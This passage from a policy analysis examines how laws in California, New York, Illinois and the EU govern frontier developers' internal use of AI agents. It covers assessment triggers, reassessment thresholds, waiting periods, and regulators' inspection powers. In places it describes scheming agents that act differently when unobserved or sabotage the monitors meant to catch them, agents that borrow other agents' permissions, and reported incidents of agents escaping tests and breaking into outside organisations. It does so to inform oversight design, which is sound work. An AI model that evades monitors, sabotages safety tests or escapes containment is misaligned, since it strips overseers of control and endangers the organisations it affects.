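Use by all engineers counts as extensive use on any reading. The law ties the review to the decision, which the company made in June, so a review in July would come too late.

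Companies may never make such a decision, because access can spread from team to team in small steps. A company could avoid missing the review by requiring it in its framework at a specific point, such as when a model first gets permission to launch training runs.

The word "extensively" limits only the review. The duties to describe how the company manages risk from internal use and to send summaries have no such threshold. If the company assesses catastrophic risk before the ten testers start, that assessment belongs in its next summary to the state. The company could therefore have to report on a model months before using it extensively.

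In California, the company first decides what "extensively" means, either by defining the word in its framework or by leaving it vague. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to define it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but it covers only who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model. If the state's Attorney General sued, the meaning of "extensively" would be for a court to decide.

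New York can settle what counts as extensive use more easily, because its new office can adopt rules to implement the Act. The office could define the term by permissions and computing power as well as by the number of users, and companies would probably apply that definition in all three states. The Illinois Act gives its agency no similar general power, but from 2028 auditors will have to interpret "extensive".

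### What SB 53's first year has produced

The public can read the frameworks, including the parts on internal use, and the transparency reports on released models. Companies may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

The public cannot read the summaries on internal use, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. It also cannot easily learn how many there are, because the law does not require anyone to publish the number. Five companies would have sent the Office of Emergency Services 15 summaries by the end of September 2026 if each had filed every three months, and possibly none if all had chosen a yearly schedule. The office's first annual report is due by 1 January 2027, but it has to cover only critical safety incidents,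 in anonymous and combined form.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed study of how California is putting the law into practice, and it is therefore mostly about the law's design. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The study calls the law a "critical first step" and says California still needs three things: better capacity to evaluate models, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation is the end point of the internal use that the law is supposed to cover. Contributors to the study have since moved to the Office of Emergency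 Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has the benefit of inside knowledge but is not a detached assessment.

SB 53 still gives the office little ability to verify what companies report about internal use. The office receives a summary of the company's own assessment but has no express power to demand the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper make the same criticism, and add that the law does not specify which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. An official can compare a summary with the published framework and the previous summary. If the summary is consistent with both but wrong, the official would probably need an employee's tip or an accident to find out.

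Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

### Whether the laws are enough for now

The best argument for leaving the laws as they are is that nobody yet knows what stricter rules should contain. Ziosi et al. call this an evidence dilemma, because AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad methods, while waiting leaves the public unprotected. A law that makes companies write down their methods and follow them is a light burden and can reveal bad practice. Before SB 53, the main developers published frameworks voluntarily and could ignore them without breaking any law specific to AI.

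The approach is also spreading. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Similar laws let a company write one framework for several states. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. OpenAI's support suggests the duties are workable, but it could also mean they demand little.

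The evidence argument is weaker for internal use than for released models, because so few people can learn from the evidence. SB 53 lists incident reports and employees' reports as documents that the state may pass to the legislature or the federal government, but it does not list internal-use summaries. New York's Act expressly lets its office share them with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already have. Officials in several states could then compare what a company had told each of them.

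Critics think disclosure is the wrong tool, or at least an insufficient one. Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The three state laws do cover such uses, but a developer can meet a duty to describe its safeguards without having adequate ones. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this point about SB 53 as a whole, concluding that "mere transparency is insufficient".

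Kwon and Casper compare AI with industries in which the government oversees internal activity before anything reaches the public. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial plans and results to the FDA before and during testing. The comparison shows that early oversight is possible, though both regulators had decades to learn what to look for. Their paper dates from January 2026, and their criticism that nobody independently verifies what companies report will be less true in Illinois once audits begin in 2028.

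The critics are right about research agents. A company can comply with SB 53 while giving an agent broad access to its training code, as long as it has described its approach, followed it and summarised whatever it assessed. The law is still much better than nothing as a first step towards finding out what companies do, and California's government does not treat it as finished. In a press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

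### The federal attempt to override the states

President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating it anyway. The warning did not cancel any state law, since that would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework by 1 September, when Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Crowell & Moring thought federal legislation was unlikely in the near term.

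The state laws already make some provision for federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. All three laws also let a developer meet some state duties by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent. In California and New York, this option covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, so the framework and the regular internal-use summaries would still be required. In Illinois, it can cover the whole Act if the federal standard also requires outside audits. A federal standard that met the Illinois conditions but dealt only lightly with internal use could therefore weaken the duty to send summaries in Illinois, while companies would still have to send them in California and New York.

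## Setting when an internal system must be assessed, and assessed again

A rule can require that a product be assessed before it goes on sale. An AI agent used inside a company may never have a launch date, because staff can come to rely on it gradually while they test, retrain and extend it. A rule on internal systems therefore needs another event to trigger the first assessment, and a way to tell when to repeat it.

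No single event works well as the trigger for assessment. The best combination is probably to place basic duties on the developer as a whole, require an assessment before staff use a new model for anything except testing, and require another when an agent gets important new permissions or has improved by a set amount since the last one.

### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
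|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large new models, before training ends | Gains from new tools or from more computing power per task | Train a smaller model on a large one's answers |
| Measured capability | A dangerous ability, whatever produced it | Abilities that nobody tests for | Choose easy tests, or train the model to pass them |
| First real use | Systems that staff start to rely on | Harm during training and testing | Call real work a pilot |
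| Number of users | Spread through the company | A few people running thousands of agents | Keep access just below the limit |
| New permissions | Growth in what a system can reach | A more capable model with the same permissions | Grant broad permissions at the start |
| The developer as a whole | Every system in the company, including unreported ones | Companies below the size threshold | Move research to a separate company |

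Training compute is the easiest of these to check in advance, because a company has to reserve many chips before a large training run starts. But it gives no information about what happens after training. Kwon and Casper suggest a similar limit on the total computing power a system has used in operation, with an assessment required once the system passes it. This would be hard to game and would restrict how much an unassessed system could do. It might track risk poorly, however, because a thousand copies of an agent that tidies spreadsheets could reach the limit long before a single agent that rewrites security code.

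Frontier developers already use measured capability in their own safety policies. Pistillo quotes the thresholds for automated AI research as they stood around the start of 2026:

- **OpenAI** tests whether a system can accelerate AI research, including by increasing its own capability.
- **Anthropic** has one threshold for a model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" and another for one that causes a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which is growth in computing power and in how efficiently training uses it.
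- **Google DeepMind** has one for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and another for a model that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost.

The choice between an acceleration threshold and an automation threshold makes a large difference. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November 2026 report found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, which could well count as substantial acceleration. Yet in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen finds early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI can't yet automate AI research. If a regulator adopted only the automation threshold, research might speed up severalfold before the threshold was met.

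OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss. A limit on loss alone would have treated them as nearly the same model, although their capability scores were 127 and 149.

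Developers can also game loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still consider loss harder to game than a safety case, a company's written argument that its model is safe.

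First real use fits the purpose of assessment best, because that is when mistakes start to have consequences, but it is hard to identify. Kwon and Casper would look at how a system functions: whether the organisation relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Only the company can easily answer those questions.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, avoids much of this difficulty by treating everything except safety testing as use. Under the rule annawang prefers, a company saves a version of its model, called a checkpoint, and files a hash of it with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. Staff may then do only safety testing on that checkpoint until a fixed number of days has passed. Nobody has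 to decide when testing turned into reliance, although an engineer could still describe useful work as a test.

The number of users is the weakest trigger for assessment, as the dispute over "extensively" in SB 53 suggests. It is even weaker when agents call other agents, because the agent that does most of the work may have no human users.

Permissions are more useful because a company's access system normally records when an agent gains the right to launch training runs or connect to the internet, which provides a date and a document to check. The main loophole is that an agent without a permission may be able to ask another agent that has it to act for it. A rule would have to count any access an agent has through other agents as its own.

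### Regulating the developer as a whole

Entity-based regulation puts duties on the company instead of on each model or system. A law might require every large developer to secure its unreleased models, log what its agents do and keep a team that can stop them. These duties would apply even when the company had not launched, retrained or extended any system.

The best argument for this approach is that an internal system has no clear boundaries. Kwon and Casper describe agents that call other systems, modify the code those systems depend on and start training runs that change how the agents will behave later. A single assessed system can also split into several variants that develop separately. If a law applies to "the system", the company and the regulator first have to agree on which of these things counts as the system, which is much harder than agreeing on who the company is.

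Existing laws and bills include parts of this approach. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require every covered developer to take part in an evaluation programme, whether or not it had deployed anything. New York's registration duty also falls on the developer.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log all its computing work and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much went to customers, to research that makes AI more capable, and to other purposes. An auditor would check the figures. The proposal is meant to slow AI development, but a regulator could also use the figures to decide where to investigate, for example if the share used by internal agents doubled in a month.

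Entity-based duties cannot replace assessments of particular systems, because a company with excellent general policies may still give a badly tested agent access to its training code. The duties also depend on how the law defines a covered company. A revenue test like California's could miss a laboratory that sells nothing, so a threshold based on computing power would suit such a laboratory better.

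### What the EU's Code of Practice requires, and when

The Code of Practice combines several of these triggers. It binds only companies that have signed it, and only for models the AI Act covers.

| Measure | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, with evaluations when training compute, computing power in use, or the model's tools and access pass set points |
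| 4.1 | Define its own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable |
| 4.2 | Go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable |
| 7.1 | Describe in a Model Report how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| 7.3 | Outline in the report how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI |
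| 7.6 | Update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has more tools |

Measure 4.2 is the most important of these for a research agent, because it covers "use" as well as development and release. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk in an agent could not keep using the agent internally while postponing its public launch. But Measure 4.1 lets the company decide what risk is acceptable, and Kwon and Casper worry that developers will describe their own offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

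A company must assess a model before it has to report the detailed results. It must submit the Model Report, which contains those results, only when it places the model on the market. For a model that is not on the market, the AI Office mainly gets the company's Safety and Security Framework, a "high-level description" of its processes. The Office could therefore know that the company tests for automated research without knowing that a model had passed the test.

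This gap may be narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest. They accept that, under Recital 97, most internal models would count as placed on the market once the company builds them into a working system. If so, the Model Report should be due then too, and the company would have to disclose in it that the model was helping to build its successor. The Commission could settle this by stating that the report is due when a company first uses a model internally in the EU.

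### What an assessment before first internal use would contain

Stix and colleagues offer the fullest outline of what developers should do before they use a highly capable system internally. They leave out most small, specialised systems, with exceptions such as the models that monitor other models. Combined with the contents of the Code's Model Report, their recommendations suggest an assessment of a new research agent along these lines:

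1. **Description.** The company identifies the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, the staff who will use it and the work they will give it.
2. **Capability tests.** Evaluators measure how well the agent does AI research, finds security flaws and works without help. They test the version that staff will use, since results for the public model say little about a "helpful-only" one.
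3. **Scheming tests.** Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Evaluators look for signs of it, such as an agent that behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved.
4. **Control tests.** Evaluators assume that the agent is hostile and check whether the safeguards would still hold. They might instruct it to hide a flaw in training code, then see whether the company's ordinary monitoring catches it.
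5. **Access and security.** The company decides who can use the agent and under what conditions, with tiers based on need. It also protects the model against theft, by its own staff as well as by outsiders.
6. **Decision.** People outside the research team decide whether use can begin, set conditions and write down what would require a new assessment.

Stix and colleagues recommend two bodies for the last step, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. They also recommend that the company write a system card (a summary of the system's abilities, tests and safeguards) before internal use begins, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The company would agree emergency plans with governments in case everything else failed.

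A company that already tests its models before release already does most of this work, but it would have to do it earlier and, because internal agents have wider permissions, in more realistic conditions. Step 6 is the weak point. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, an article for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block internal use, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own activities.

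### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require a risk assessment each time a company began training a new frontier model or using one internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also announced two steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily.

The first is an experimental waiting period of 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic's own wait could also grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’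 on AI*).

As a second step, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay.

The waiting period is a real restriction on internal use, and the two weeks would give evaluators time to find problems before the model starts changing its successors. But the quoted commitment ends after a set number of days, whatever the tests find. It also leaves Anthropic to judge which models advance the frontier, and it allows staff to use a new model immediately for other work, such as writing product code.

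Forecasters have tried to estimate how much these measures would slow AI development. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the effect of the training delay at a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though this may be slightly too low. The delay happens once, and other research continues in the meantime. A wait that applied to every new model would add up:

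| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). That paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not independent support for Lifland's. The estimates, which Lifland stresses are uncertain, assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Both analyses find modest delays because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one waits.

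In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a competitor while barely affecting when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Häggström finds 14 days wholly inadequate, since waiting that long for each of six more generations of models would gain the world only 84 days, and he criticises Anthropic for not adopting the longer wait by itself. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which may explain why Anthropic has not done so. That pressure is a good reason to put a waiting period into law, where it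 would bind competitors as well.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe two other ways to restrict which models do AI research. A lag permits only models of a certain age, or models no more capable than those, while a freeze bars any model above a fixed level of capability. They slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, and would ideally combine such a cap with a restriction on models.

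Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would restrict companies' internal research to publicly released models. The public could then see what was driving progress, and an inspector could check compliance against a list of products. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. A serious drawback is that a company would have to release its best model to use it for research, which gives it a reason to release even a model that is too dangerous for the public.

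### How ten small updates can avoid a reassessment

The first assessment of an agent may soon be out of date. Suppose a company assesses a research agent that finishes 30% of its tasks without help, and the rule requires a new assessment whenever an update raises that rate by ten percentage points or more. Over ten weeks, the company installs ten updates that each raise the rate by two points. The agent now finishes 50% of its tasks, two-thirds more than the version the company assessed, but no single update was large enough to require a new assessment.

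This can happen unintentionally, but a company that wanted to avoid an assessment could also easily divide one large update into ten. The Code of Practice has a similar weakness. A signatory must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined", and Kwon and Casper point out that the signatory could call each small change immaterial. Machinery law's test for a substantial modification is also written for a single change, so it suits robots better than software that changes every week.

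Under **a cumulative threshold**, the company compares each version with the last one it assessed, rather than the one it used last week, so small gains add up. In the example, the agent has risen from 30% to 40% by the fifth update, which requires an assessment. By the tenth, it has risen from 40% to 50%, which requires another. Similarly, annawang's proposal compares every checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. If an assessed agent splits into variants, the company should compare each with the assessed version it came from.

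A cumulative threshold is also easier to measure. Evaluators would need about 8,400 test tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 32% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 350 to detect a rise from 30% to 40%. A company that assessed each update separately could truthfully report finding no significant improvement ten times in a row.

The main weakness is that the threshold covers only what the company measures. An agent could become much better at evading its monitors while its success rate stayed at 30%. The rule would need several measures, including some the developers had not trained the agent on.

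Assessments on **fixed dates** catch changes that no test was designed to find. If they happen every three months, nobody has to argue about whether a change was material. But in the example, the agent would reach 50% in week ten and work for another three weeks before anyone assessed it. The company could also install its largest update the day after an assessment and use it for almost three months before the next one.

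The right interval between assessments depends on how fast models improve, and that rate has changed sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that a measure of loss for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At these rates, the improvement between quarterly assessments would have grown roughly sevenfold, from about 0.006 to 0.039. The figures come from one company and a test set drawn from its own code, and loss does not measure danger. Still, if a law had fixed the interval in 2025, models would have changed far more between assessments in 2026, so an agency should be able to shorten it.

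**Approval of new permissions** controls what the agent is allowed to do rather than how capable it is. The company could install all ten updates without waiting, but the agent would need approval from outside the research team before it could launch larger training runs or reach the internet. This is similar to the ECB's procedure for changed bank models, and evaluators would spend their time mainly on changes that increase the possible harm.

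Permissions can also grow without any change in the access system. When the agent succeeded at 30% of its tasks, engineers probably checked all its work. At 50%, they may approve its code after a glance, and later stop looking at it. The agent can then change code without review, although nobody granted it that permission. A good rule would count removing a human check as granting a new permission.

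An internal system should routinely be assessed before any new permissions are approved. It should also be reassessed when its gains in ability add up to a set threshold, and by a fixed date if neither trigger occurs. In the example, the company would reassess the agent after the fifth and tenth updates, and sooner if it wanted to extend the agent's access. If neither happened, it would still assess the agent every few months.

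### Who should be exempt

These gates could slow ordinary research, much of which is harmless, and researchers often can't tell in advance which model they will need. The disruption is smaller than it first appears because staff can keep using the previous model, which is also why the forecasters found waiting periods weak. If a gate delays dangerous progress by only a few weeks, it is unlikely to ruin a research programme.

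Safety research is a harder case, because the people who study a new model's dangers need that model. A rule could offer several exemptions:

| Exemption | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of the new model itself | Evaluators can start at once | Some useful work may pass as testing |
| Safety research that uses the new model as a worker | Safety work gets the best tools | An untested model helps to build the safeguards |
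| Models below a fixed level of capability | Small experiments stay free | The level needs regular updating |
| Emergencies | A company can respond quickly to an attack or accident | Companies may declare emergencies too readily |

Evaluators have to run a model to assess it, and they should do so in a closed environment, with only the permissions the tests require.

An exemption for safety research in general is much riskier. Anthropic's waiting period seems to include one, because it restricts only research aimed at improving capabilities. The boundary between safety and capabilities research is unclear, because a better method for making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, and would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They would have companies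 publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies had not classed as capabilities research, so that outsiders could challenge the classification.

Even with a perfect definition, a company might unknowingly use a scheming system in place of its safety researchers, a risk that Stix and colleagues warn about. Such a system could sabotage the tests and monitors meant to catch it, so safety research is among the last jobs that a company should give to an unassessed model. Researchers should be free to study a new model immediately, but they should use an assessed model to help them.

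For emergencies, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early for one incident, such as stopping a model that was already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or cancel the decision. This exception is narrow enough to be hard to abuse, provided the auditor can answer within hours.

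## Finding out what exists through disclosure, inspection and audit

A regulator that can demand documents still has to know which ones to ask for. Suppose an official asks an AI developer for the safety tests on the model it released in May. The company sends a complete and honest file, which doesn't cover the stronger model that researchers have been using since July. The official didn't ask about that model because nothing outside the company showed that it existed. An inspector can see a robotic cell that a company has built for itself, but a model is a file on a server, and the chips that run it look the same whether they are serving customers or training its successor.

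The best solution to this circular problem is probably to make developers list their important internal systems without being asked, and to have someone outside the company check the list. Neither the EU nor the three states with frontier AI laws clearly require such a list. The EU comes closest, because a developer must notify the Commission when a model it plans to release reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk. But a developer can argue that this duty does not cover a model it never plans to release.

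### From a register to an inspector in the building

Authorities can look into a company at several depths:

| Remedy | What an authority learns | What it still cannot tell | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of developers | Which companies to ask | Which models they use internally | New York and Illinois, from 2027 |
| List of internal systems | Which systems exist and what they do | Whether the list is complete | No clear requirement yet |
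| Summaries of risk assessments | How a company rates its own risks | Whether its tests support the rating | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| Raw evaluation data | Whether the results match the summary | What the company never tested | EU, on request, for models the AI Act covers |
| Access to the model | What the model does in the authority's own tests | How staff use it from day to day | EU, on request, for models the AI Act covers |
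| Inspectors on site | Logs, permissions and working habits | What happens between visits | EU, for AI systems but not models |

The list is the least burdensome remedy that directly addresses the circular problem, but it needs a limit, since a developer may run thousands of agents at once. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, offers a workable one. The list would cover models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems that train and run them. The definition deliberately includes models that customers can also use, so a company could not leave a research agent off the list just because the public can buy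 the same model.

An entry might give the model's version, the date staff first used it, its tasks and permissions, and the released model closest to it. An authority could then compare the whole list with the company's computing records. If a company has 100,000 chips, and its training runs, customers and listed internal systems account for 80,000, officials can ask what the other 20,000 were used for. The fortnightly computing log that Dean and Larsen propose would supply these figures. This check would miss a small model, or a large one that the company had filed under the wrong heading. Officials would therefore also need access records and, sometimes, an employee willing to talk.

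### What the AI Office can demand about a model

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, request the documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep. It can also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The AI Office may begin with a less formal "structured dialogue" with the company.

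A request has to specify the information the Commission wants, which brings back the circular problem, but the Commission does not have to name a model. It could ask for a list of every model above the computing threshold that staff in the EU use for real work, which is specific enough. A developer might reply that unreleased models are outside the Act, so a list of them cannot be necessary for assessing compliance. The Commission could reasonably answer that it cannot judge whether a model is outside the Act until it knows how the company uses it.

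The Commission can also act on an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can issue an alert about a model by simple majority, after which the Commission can request information or evaluate the model. An alert has to include the relevant facts, so the panel must already know something about the model.

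If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risk at EU level. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must specify the kind of access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for source code, model weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees".

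Employee-level access is the most valuable part for internal systems, because it lets evaluators test the version that staff use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. With those logs, a company could study the tests and prepare its model for the next round. But switching them off also makes it harder for the company to notice if somebody misuses the access.

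The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may shrink an already small pool of experts, since many people who know internal systems well learned about them by working with the developers. The AI Office also has limited capacity. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

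### Whether its officials can enter the building

Under the EU AI Act, regulators cannot enter a developer's premises to inspect a general-purpose model. Articles 91 and 92 provide for documents, information and technical access, and the implementing regulation adds no power of entry. Reading "access to the infrastructure" as a right to enter a data centre would be a stretch.

The rules for AI systems are different. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, national authorities must have the power to inspect sites unannounced and to enter a firm's business premises to find breaches and collect evidence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* shows that the AI Office now has all the powers of such an authority over the systems it supervises, and Digital Policy Alert dates these powers from 2 August 2026.

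The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in the same group. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals to the Digital Omnibus that the Office's competence extends to deployers within that group. A research agent that a frontier developer builds on its own model and gives to its Dublin engineers closely fits this description. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, such as certain high-risk systems and systems for law enforcement, but an ordinary research agent is not among them.

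Officials could probably inspect the agent on site, but only to enforce the light duties on AI systems. To enforce the duties on systemic risk, which apply to the model inside the agent, they have to rely on requests and technical access. It is unclear how far a case about the model could rely on what officials saw while inspecting the agent. The recitals suggest caution, because they bar the AI Office from using one general power to avoid the limits on another.

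According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, an earlier draft by national governments compared the inspection powers to those in competition law, with access to "premises, documents, employees and data". Even powers that wide would not apply outside the EU, and most frontier developers do their research in the United States, where European officials have no right of entry. The AI Office may therefore learn more from remote access to a model than from visiting a developer's sales office in the EU.

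### The first requests and the dispute over their reach

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler, who represents providers of such models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

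Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions to the news site Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

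The questions about theft and containment also matter for internal models, but the one about monitoring after release does not. The reported topics did not include a list of the systems a company uses internally. The AI Office also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. An unreleased model has no downstream providers, so employees are the most likely source of reports about it.

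In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into outside organisations. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

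Questions such as "how many incidents" are much better for finding out about internal systems, because they do not depend on knowing which models were involved. The Commission could ask them only because the companies had disclosed some incidents publicly.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' interviews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly excludes development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes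 and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but weaker support for an interpretation of the current law. The law on genetically modified micro-organisms covers work in a closed laboratory from the start, whereas the AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. A model can also affect the EU market without being placed on it.

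The Commission has a stronger case if it relies on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Both companies have to assess and reduce the risks of those models and protect them against theft. A failed test environment is evidence of how well a company does this, even if the Act did not cover the test. That may justify the Commission's questions but not a fine for the escape. The dispute over whether the Act covers testing also matters less for an agent that staff rely on for real work, because the testing exclusion no longer applies.

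The Commission had reached no finding by early December. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

A US agency would need a law authorizing it to inspect a frontier developer. It would usually also need a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches.

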